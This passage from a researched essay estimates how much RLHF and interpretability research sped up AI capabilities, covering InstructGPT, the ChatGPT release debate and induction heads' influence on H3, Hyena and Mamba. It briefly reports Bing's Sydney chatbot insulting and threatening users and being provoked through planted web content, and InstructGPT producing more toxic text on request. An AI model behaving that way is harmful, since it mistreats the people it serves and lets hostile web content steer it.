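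Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often had to work from a few published scores. One technique trained a checking model on people's judgments of each step in a mathematical solution, rather than only on whether the final answer was right. It raised the score by about 8 percentage points. In the same study, a model with roughly 200 times more training computation scored 20 points higher, so they estimated that the technique was equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8. This assumes that multiplying computation by the same factor always adds the same number of points, which nobody can check with two data points.

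Their results for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, depend heavily on the choice of test. When people rated the answers, supervised fine-tuning improved the model by more than a 30-fold increase in its size would have, and RLHF then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have, for a combined gain equivalent to an increase of over 3,900-fold. On a few standard language benchmarks the gain was equivalent to an increase of over 130-fold, and on many others there was no gain.

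The time such a gain saves is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate of progress. If ordinary progress is worth a tenfold increase in training computation each year, a gain of 3,900 equals 3.6 years and a gain of 130 equals 2.1 years. It is very hard to believe that InstructGPT brought AI forward by three and a half years. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the 3,900 overly optimistic, because the ratings measured exactly what the training had aimed to improve.

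They also warn that a high gain may only mean that extra computation does little for that score. One estimate for a mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their methods do especially well. Most of these techniques help with a narrow set of tasks, while more training computation helps with nearly everything. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore worth much less than a fivefold increase in training computation.

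The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 period, and the gains change with scale. Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gains from asking a model to reason step by step, using data from newer models, and found they were smaller. The method is still useful, but it needs current measurements of both the improvement and the rate of progress.

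METR's work on task horizons provides one current rate of progress. An AI agent's task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. David Demitri Africa (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly 129 days. At that rate, a technique that lengthened the horizon by 10% would be worth about 18 days of progress. The horizon fits the formula better than a benchmark score does because it covers long practical tasks. But the 18 days is still a gross lead, with no allowance for replacement or overhang, and it applies only if the technique would help the best models and not just the one in the experiment.

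### Why the two methods disagree

The bottom-up example gave 2.4 weeks, more than ten times what the top-down method gave for the whole field in a year. The two estimates could both be right, because a few results may account for most of the effect. If a thousand alignment projects together bring capabilities forward by seven days, the average is about ten minutes each. But if one project accounts for five of those days, the average understates its effect about 700-fold and overstates the effect of the others more than threefold.

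Christiano wrote that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 might have sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" in that period, or a few days in total. He called this a wild guess. The top-down formula gives about the same percentage, 0.4%, for the entire field. If his guess is anywhere near right, either a very large part of the field's effect came from a handful of people, or 0.4% is too low for those years.

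The better method depends on when someone makes the estimate. A funder reading a proposal can't tell whether it will be the one project in a thousand with an unusually large effect, so a sensible starting estimate is close to the average for all projects, or higher if the work is unusually close to a commercial bottleneck. A critic looking back at a famous result already knows it was unusual and should trace its actual effects. Conventional projects tend to be more replaceable, since someone else is likely to have the same idea within months. An eccentric project is less likely to speed anything up, but if it does, it may bring capabilities forward by years.

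### Adding up the effects of different causes

Christiano objected to high estimates of ChatGPT's effect on investment partly because they left too little room for other causes. These included OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models). He wrote that the causes should add up to 100% of the variation in AI investment, "not 100000%", which is a good check against crediting each cause with the whole effect.

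One reply was that individual counterfactual effects can correctly add up to more than the total. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each founder's effect is the whole company, and the two effects add up to two companies. This is valid because each effect is measured separately, by considering what would have happened without that person.

Christiano later acknowledged, in defence of the estimate he had criticised, that the causes' shares of the variance should add up to 100% but their effect sizes need not. Suppose investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion and a hundred independent causes contribute equally to the variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each cause contributes a hundredth of 100², which is 100. The square root of that is 10, so each cause typically moves investment up or down by $10 billion. The sizes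 of the hundred effects add up to $1,000 billion, but the standard deviation is only a tenth of that because many of the effects cancel out.

The 100% limit is therefore too strict for effect sizes, but an assessor still can't add up separate estimates to get the effect of a whole field. If twelve projects each have a net acceleration of 2.4 weeks, they didn't necessarily bring AI forward by 29 weeks in total, because some may have needed each other, like the two founders.

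Adding up each team's counterfactual effect can also give a total that is too low. If two safety teams are about to discover the same technique, and nobody else is, stopping only one of them wouldn't delay the discovery. Each team's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, although together they are responsible for the whole acceleration. A funder who supports only one of the teams can reasonably estimate its effect as zero, but that estimate is wrong for anyone who funds both or proposes a rule for the whole field, because their decision affects both teams.

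## Human feedback training and the commercial chatbot

RLHF is the standard example of capability spillover. In a little over five years, it went from an experiment with simulated robots to the training of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Several of its developers worked on it for safety reasons. They and their critics have argued in public about how many weeks of acceleration it caused, which is rare for alignment research.

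### From simulated robots to language models

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. An engineer could write a rough formula for the reward, but the robot might score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. They connected this to the wider worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that don't match human values. They also wrote that overcoming the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", so they expected a capability gain from the start.

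Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the system then trained to get a high predicted reward. If the network gives the two clips total rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

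e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people actually made.

The method needed little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of it was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical.

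He wanted to move to language models at once, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which had to build much of the software it needed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the team used 5,000 human comparisons to train a model to continue text in a particular style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. When the task was summarising articles, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences.

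A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described models that summarised Reddit posts better than much larger models trained only by supervised fine-tuning. By then the method seemed ready for practical use, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a question might get more questions in reply. With the help of about 40 contractors, they changed this in three steps:

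1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
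3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

Step 3 can go wrong if the model finds odd answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by step 1. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the quantity to maximise was

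*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₁(*y* | *x*)].

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₁ is the probability that the step 1 model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more likely since step 1 loses 2.3β from its score.

Supervised fine-tuning stops after step 1. The dispute about ChatGPT is largely about how much steps 2 and 3 added.

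Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They also preferred it 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only gone through the first step of InstructGPT's training, supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations.

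The extra training took little compute. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second). The supervised step took 4.9, or 0.1% of that, and training the full InstructGPT model took 60, or 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They presented this as a lesson for alignment research, but it also applies to improving a commercial product.

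These preferences don't show that InstructGPT knew more or reasoned better. It did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into step 3. It did become more reliable, making things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful text, about as toxic when the prompt made no such request, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text. During training, the contractors prioritized helping the user over avoiding harm. Much of what RLHF added in 2022 was therefore obedience, which customers wanted, but its safety depends on who gives the instructions.

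OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on slightly different data. OpenAI started from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series and trained it on data that included conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

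### The January 2023 estimates

Christiano defended his research that month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that it had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He accepted that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person to cause. But he didn't think it was a major harm for something like ChatGPT to get people's attention a week earlier, because so little work was going into reducing AI risk in 2018 that a week of it mattered little.

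Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had already advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which he called approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

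That last claim was too strong, since GPT-3.5 was already considerably better than GPT-3 before any RLHF. Christiano also thought at first that the $10 billion figure was unreasonable, and asked how much AI investment Habryka thought there was.

Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year and that products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of the product-driven variation to be responsible for $10 billion, which seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years.

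Once he saw how broad the total was, Christiano said he would probably accept the $10 billion, an increase of 2–5%. The two still ended up with very different estimates of the time involved.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each of those dollars on timing | Same as other AI investment | 3–5 times as large |
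| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

Christiano thought that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. This looks reasonable. If AI spending was growing by 50% a year, a lasting increase of 2–5% would make it reach any given level 18 to 44 days sooner. His estimate is about a third of that, which allows for bottlenecks that money can't quickly remove. He widened the range to 1–4 weeks to cover all the effects of releasing ChatGPT.

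Habryka's main reason for a higher figure was that money attracted by ChatGPT would go much more directly into building very general AI than most AI investment does. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by Habryka's factor of 3–5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, which accounts for most of their disagreement. Habryka described the guess behind this factor as random. A factor above 1 seems right, because the $200–500 billion included a lot of spending that had little to do with frontier language models. But some of the money that followed ChatGPT went to companies that only put a new interface on someone else's model.

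A third commenter thought the total was too high. He calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when they employed only 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. An extra $10 billion would be a much larger share of that. But this partly repeats Habryka's point that the relevant market was small, so anyone who uses the smaller total should drop most of the multiplier.

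Habryka based the rest of his 8–16 week estimate on the possibility that ChatGPT had made competition much more intense, and he expected the new money to attract more. He worried even more about Microsoft and Google being in the race, because he thought they were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and likely to make regulation harder. Someone replied that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens smaller rivals, and that a sudden shock can lead the public to support regulation.

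If alignment is easy, a careless competitor poses less risk of misaligned AI than Habryka feared. AI development would still be faster, and any damage to the regulation of misuse would remain. Applying his estimate to this case therefore means keeping the weeks of acceleration and leaving out the harm that depends on companies cutting corners on alignment.

### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

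The estimates in the table are for ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF's share depends on how successful ChatGPT would have been without it, and Habryka thought this was probably the crux. Christiano expected supervised training on good dialogues to have a very similar effect. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over controversial remarks, which had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were far weaker.

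OpenAI's own experiments favour Habryka's view. By the preference formula above, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7, and its 73% win rate over the supervised model to a lead of 1.0. Very roughly, steps 2 and 3 produced 60% of the total improvement and step 1 produced 40%. But the supervised model had learned from a single set of demonstrations, and a company without RLHF would have had strong reason to put more work into supervised training.

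Another comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had given the top rating. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that the difference was real but modest. One commenter, who had used the models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was better on the day it came out.

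This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The supervised model, 002, also relied on human ratings to choose its training examples. Some researchers count that as a simple form of reinforcement learning, and some use "RLHF" broadly enough to include it. If critics use the term for any training on human judgments, 002 was itself influenced by RLHF and can't show what would have happened without it. The comparison is fair only if they mean training with a reward model and PPO.

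Much of ChatGPT's appeal had little to do with either method. It was free, anyone could use it in a browser, and it behaved like an assistant. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on it. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than earlier ones, and the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference, but ChatGPT was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. Liam Fedus said the added conversational data had made a big difference. Supervised training could have used that data too.

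None of them claimed to know why ChatGPT became so popular, and Leike said outright that they didn't understand it. This should make everyone less confident about how much RLHF contributed to its popularity, including people who think it contributed little.

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Microsoft had accidentally run a test that showed the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that neither OpenAI's text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA did, although neither had been trained with RLHF.

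Sydney is poor evidence either way. When Heaven asked about Bing, OpenAI said only that Microsoft had customised a next-generation model that incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Sydney could also read search results, so users could put material on the web to provoke it. Its unhinged behaviour doesn't show that Microsoft had left RLHF out. Schulman later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they used the company's full set of instruction-following methods, which were its main reinforcement-learning effort at the time.

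The episode did suggest a better version of Habryka's argument. Average scores may understate RLHF's value to a company, because one appalling conversation can hurt the company more than many slightly better answers help it. One commenter guessed that the two methods differ modestly in how many good answers they produce and more in how well they prevent bad ones. That difference would matter a lot to Microsoft, but less to someone who asks for five answers and keeps the best.

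Patel later asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman said one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match even excellent human writing exactly. But he said outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" through several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, though it would have taken considerable work. He described this process as a bit more like reinforcement learning.

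He was answering from memory about a product he had helped to build. Still, his account supports Christiano on the main point, because it describes a feasible route to something like ChatGPT without a reward model or PPO. It also gives Habryka some support, since that route would have been harder and would still have needed repeated human correction. The narrow technique's share of ChatGPT's effect therefore looks greater than zero but smaller than Habryka's "at least half". If the share were one quarter, for example, RLHF's contribution would be two to seven days on Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect and two to four weeks on Habryka's.

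### Who else would have done it

Even a large contribution counts for little if someone else would have made it soon afterwards. Christiano was sure that people would have done RLHF eventually, and doubted that ChatGPT depended on his group. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Christiano thought he "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

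Habryka wasn't convinced, saying that Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka also pointed out that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system since GPT-3 was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time since GPT-3 at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

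Schulman's later interviews partly confirm Christiano's account. He told Patel that GPT-3 made him change direction. But when he described the change to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he also mentioned the work on summarising with language models, which was finishing at about the same time as GPT-3. He said he joined because he saw potential in "that whole research direction". If the summarising work helped attract him, he isn't an independent example of someone who would have worked on human feedback training anyway.

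There is better evidence about the timing of the release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, and Schulman told Manke that nobody at the company was very excited about ChatGPT because a much stronger model already existed. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), the team discussed waiting to launch the chatbot on GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Christiano had guessed that the public would notice how good language models were by then at the latest.

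Without the November release, then, the rush of investment might have started about three or four months later. Powerful AI would have been delayed by less than that, so the estimate of 1–4 weeks is plausible. Habryka's estimate of 16 weeks would mean that the release brought powerful AI forward by about as much as it did the publicity, which is possible only if the early start also made the race permanently faster.

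However, this applies only to the decision to release ChatGPT. OpenAI was already using its RLHF methods on GPT-4, so GPT-4 is not evidence of what would have happened if nobody had developed them. Christiano defended the research, but thought it reasonable to see the release as a really destructive decision by OpenAI. Critics who blame RLHF for the whole effect of the release are blaming researchers for a business decision that other people made almost two years after Christiano left the company.

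### Overhang and Nielsen's objection

Christiano also defended RLHF with the overhang argument, which holds that without it people would have noticed AI's abilities later and invested more abruptly. He would rather see transformative AI arrive when the largest training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because a company spending $1 billion can still scale up very quickly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous level, so he thought an earlier delay would gain little.

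ChatGPT fits the first part of this argument fairly well. The underlying model had existed for most of a year, few people outside the field had noticed, and investors rushed in once they could try it. Schulman goes further in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, where he is quoted as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If the missing ingredient was knowledge, people could have built something like ChatGPT years earlier.

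But the same facts can support Habryka's argument, because one successful demonstration can speed up a whole industry when the main obstacle is that people don't know what is possible. Whether the overhang cancels this speedup depends on how soon another demonstration would have come. Judging by GPT-4, it would have taken months.

The second part of Christiano's argument is much weaker if alignment is easy, because more alignment work on nearly dangerous systems helps little if those systems would have been safe anyway. A sudden jump in capability could still be bad for other reasons, such as leaving workers and governments less time to adjust. An assessor who assumes alignment is easy can therefore use the overhang to reduce the estimated number of weeks, but can't also claim its benefits for alignment.

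The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen thought that Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten very powerful AI. He argued in 2023 that practical alignment work is "extremely accelerationist". In his view, AI would not have become front-page news if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its 2016 launch. He compared alignment to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the controls help make the weapon worth having. Similarly, alignment makes AI attractive to customers, investors and governments.

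This is a good argument that a commercial AI industry needs some alignment, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of alignment research made the industry arrive sooner. If many researchers could have developed a technique, the first to do so didn't bring the industry forward by much. Nielsen compared ChatGPT with Tay, which had no effective training in how to behave. The relevant comparison is with the best chatbot OpenAI could have made without RLHF, and Schulman's account suggests that it would have been much better than Tay.

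Nielsen presented practical alignment work as a dilemma and didn't conclude that people should stop doing it. Without the work there may be no chance of building safe systems, but it also speeds up a process that he expected to end badly. If alignment is easy, the dilemma mostly disappears, because the process is much less likely to end badly with or without the work.

### Investment and training since 2023

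AI investment has grown enormously since Christiano and Habryka made their guesses, and several American technology companies now each spend around $100 billion a year or more, largely on data centres and chips. This growth would look much the same whether ChatGPT started the boom or GPT-4 had been about to start it anyway, so it doesn't prove that Habryka was right about ChatGPT. It does make it less likely that the $10 billion was a one-year effect, the case Christiano valued at less than a week. But a fixed $10 billion is now a much smaller share of the total, so the result depends on whether ChatGPT's contribution grew with the market. The figures of 8–16 weeks and 1–4 weeks are still guesses from early 2023.

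Post-training kept improving products after ChatGPT. Patel noted in 2024 that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points higher than the original's, which means it would win about 64% of comparisons between the two. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, and credited better and more plentiful data, new kinds of human annotation, and repeated cycles of release and data collection. By then this was ordinary commercial work, so safety researchers who did it were probably very easy to replace.

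Human feedback is also no longer the only practical way to apply reinforcement learning to language models. Developers now train models to reason by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such method in January 2025. It trained its R1 model's reasoning mainly with automatic checks, and used reward models based on preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful. The leading American companies don't publish how they divide their training between the two kinds of reward, but recent gains in mathematics and programming seem very unlikely to come mostly from human ratings.

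This change makes human feedback less important to today's capabilities, but it may mean the early RLHF research deserves more credit or blame. Training with automatic checks uses much the same loop as step 3, with a checking program in place of the reward model. The OpenAI teams that worked on RLHF had spent years building software for this kind of training and learning how to make it work. If that experience made reasoning models arrive sooner, it sped up AI progress in a second way, which neither Christiano nor Habryka included in their investment-based estimates.

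The second route is easy to exaggerate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* cites a long earlier literature on reinforcement learning for language, including work that rewarded translations with an automatic score. To reward correct mathematics, researchers needed language models that could solve some of the problems on their own, which came from pretraining, but they didn't need anyone to invent human feedback first. Still, if the RLHF work made reasoning models arrive even a month earlier, that would exceed Christiano's whole estimate for the release of ChatGPT.

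## Interpretability findings used to improve training

RLHF is a training method, so it was always likely to affect what models could do. Interpretability research mostly produces explanations, which don't change models until someone uses them. Engineers can draw on these explanations to design new networks, as the designers of several alternatives to the transformer did in 2022 and 2023. They can also build interpretability tools into the training process, an approach the company Goodfire began promoting in February 2026.

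### How a transformer continues a pattern

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head compares that token with the earlier ones and copies information from those that match best.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how heads continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads work together to predict "sat":

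1. A head in an early layer copies into each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" now carries a record that it followed "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for a token with that record, finds "sat", and makes "sat" a more likely next word.

The later head is the induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

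In work done for safety reasons, Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved, and switching them off in small models greatly reduced it. For large models, they had only correlational evidence.

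### Replacing attention

Attention is expensive on long texts because every token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory, gave the example of going from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, which makes attention four times as expensive rather than twice. The laboratory had been working on a cheaper alternative called a state space model, which replaces the comparisons with a running memory of fixed size. At each token *t* the model computes

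*x*ₜ = *Ax*ₜ₋₁ + *Bu*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *Du*ₜ,

where *u* is the input, *x* is the memory, *y* is the output, and training sets *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. By 2022 these models did well on audio but predicted language worse than transformers did.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used induction-head research to investigate why state space models were worse than transformers at language modeling. Small models were given two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the text. In the other, associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and had to answer "2" when it saw "a" again. Existing state space models did badly on both, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to solve them.

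H3 combines two state space models, one that keeps the last few tokens and one that can hold a token for the rest of the text. Multiplications between them act as gates. If "2" follows "a", one gate lets "2" into the second model, and when "a" appears again, another gate lets "2" out. This is close to the two steps of an induction head.

The results below include perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space models.

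| Design | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Does not apply |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which is evidence that an interpretability finding helped someone build a better language model. The finding looks much less important in the last column, where the models have two attention layers. Gated State Spaces almost completely failed the marker task, yet with those layers it came within 0.2 of H3 and beat the transformer. Attention layers can apparently supply the missing recall, so a designer who keeps a few of them gains little from H3. These models had only about 125 million parameters, though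 Fu and colleagues also trained H3 hybrids with up to 2.7 billion.

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues removed attention altogether. Their layer, Hyena, alternates gates with long convolutions, which combine each token with all the earlier ones using weights that depend on distance. They chose the design using test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They wrote in a blog post with the same title (Hazy Research, 2023) that the work "would not have been possible without" several lines of research, including interpretability, earlier state space models and better ways to specify convolutions.

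Hyena solved associative recall on texts of 131,000 tokens with 97% accuracy. At 355 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training computation, though the saving was close to zero in a smaller pair of models. Hyena ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention at 64,000 tokens but no faster on short texts, and the two were equally fast somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

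The match with transformers didn't last. In December 2023 the same laboratory trained many designs, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same data. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reported that the best attention-free models still had consistently worse perplexity than transformers.

### From Mamba to the hybrids of 2026

That month, Gu and Dao (2023) proposed Mamba, a better state space model. Earlier ones applied the same update to every token. Mamba calculates *B*, *C* and the size of each update from the current token, so it can, for example, store an important name and ignore a filler word. Gu and Dao used two artificial tasks to explain why this was needed. One was the induction-head task, and they cited Olsson and colleagues on why that task mattered. Mamba solved this task on texts of over a million tokens. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters performed as well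 as transformers twice its size.

The designs differ in how their cost grows with the number of tokens, *N*.

| Design | Growth in cost | Going from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | *N*² | 4 times the cost |
| H3 and Hyena | *N* log *N* | About 2.1 times |
| Mamba | *N* | 2 times |
| Hybrid with some full attention | *N*² in the attention layers, *N* in the others | Between 2 and 4 times |
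| Hybrid whose attention covers only recent tokens | *N* | 2 times |

Developers adopted the hybrid designs. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes both kinds in the table as recent practice in frontier models, with a speed advantage starting at about 8,000 tokens. Examples include the Chinese models Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. The leading American companies don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those are hybrids too.

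*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public measurement of what hybrids gain. The researchers took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that keeps a running memory. They changed little else. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same error in predicting web text with 35% fewer. It also did better on long documents. When the researchers extended both models to long texts in the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a standard test at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. With a newer extension method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

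These are large gains in general capability, but interpretability deserves little of the credit. Gated DeltaNet descends from a layer that other researchers published in 2021, the year before the induction-heads paper. Merrill and colleagues justify their design with mathematical theory about which problems each type of layer can solve. Recurrent layers can track something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable in a program, while attention can look up exact details from earlier text. They prove that a hybrid can solve some problems that neither type can solve alone.

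*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) similarly credits the three main improvements in the latest version of Mamba to the theory of state space models. One converts a continuous equation into separate steps more accurately, another uses complex numbers so that the memory can rotate, and the third does more calculation each time the chip reads the memory. With 1.5 billion parameters, the best version averaged 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer across language tests and 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet.

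The induction-head work mainly helped diagnose a weakness of recurrent layers, which are bad at copying and recall. Fu and colleagues had measured this weakness, and Merrill and colleagues keep some attention layers because of it. Induction heads made it clearer why the weakness matters for language. But researchers had used associative recall to test neural networks since the mid-2010s, and anyone who compared recurrent and attention-based models on long documents would probably have noticed the problem soon.

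Interpretability researchers are now studying hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the attention layers retrieve information, while the recurrent layers help determine what to retrieve. This finding might help engineers decide where to put attention layers in future models, but so far it only explains designs they had already built for other reasons.

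### Do these advances last?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an alignment forum, presented H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author didn't expect H3 or Hyena to speed up AI progress much, and thought this type of design was unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example made the author take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

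One commenter replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of them had contributed to the best models or kept working at larger scale. The commenter saw this as a case of the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation usually beat designs that build in human insight. But the commenter added that because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next advance, and a single success could have a very large effect.

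Three years of hybrid models have weakened this reply but not refuted it. H3 and Hyena did not last, but Mamba did. Gu and Dao had used the induction-head task to explain Mamba's central idea, and Nvidia and others have since put Mamba-2 into large models. So "none" is now too strong, but "few" still looks right.

Another commenter objected that interpretability had led to "just as few improvements to model alignment", and that more papers had used it for capabilities. The commenter found this unsurprising because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them, and advised researchers to study models' values instead of models in general. Others answered that the most ambitious interpretability work aims to understand models fully, so a lack of immediate fixes doesn't count against it. They also named a few alignment techniques that came from studying models' internals, such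 as changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

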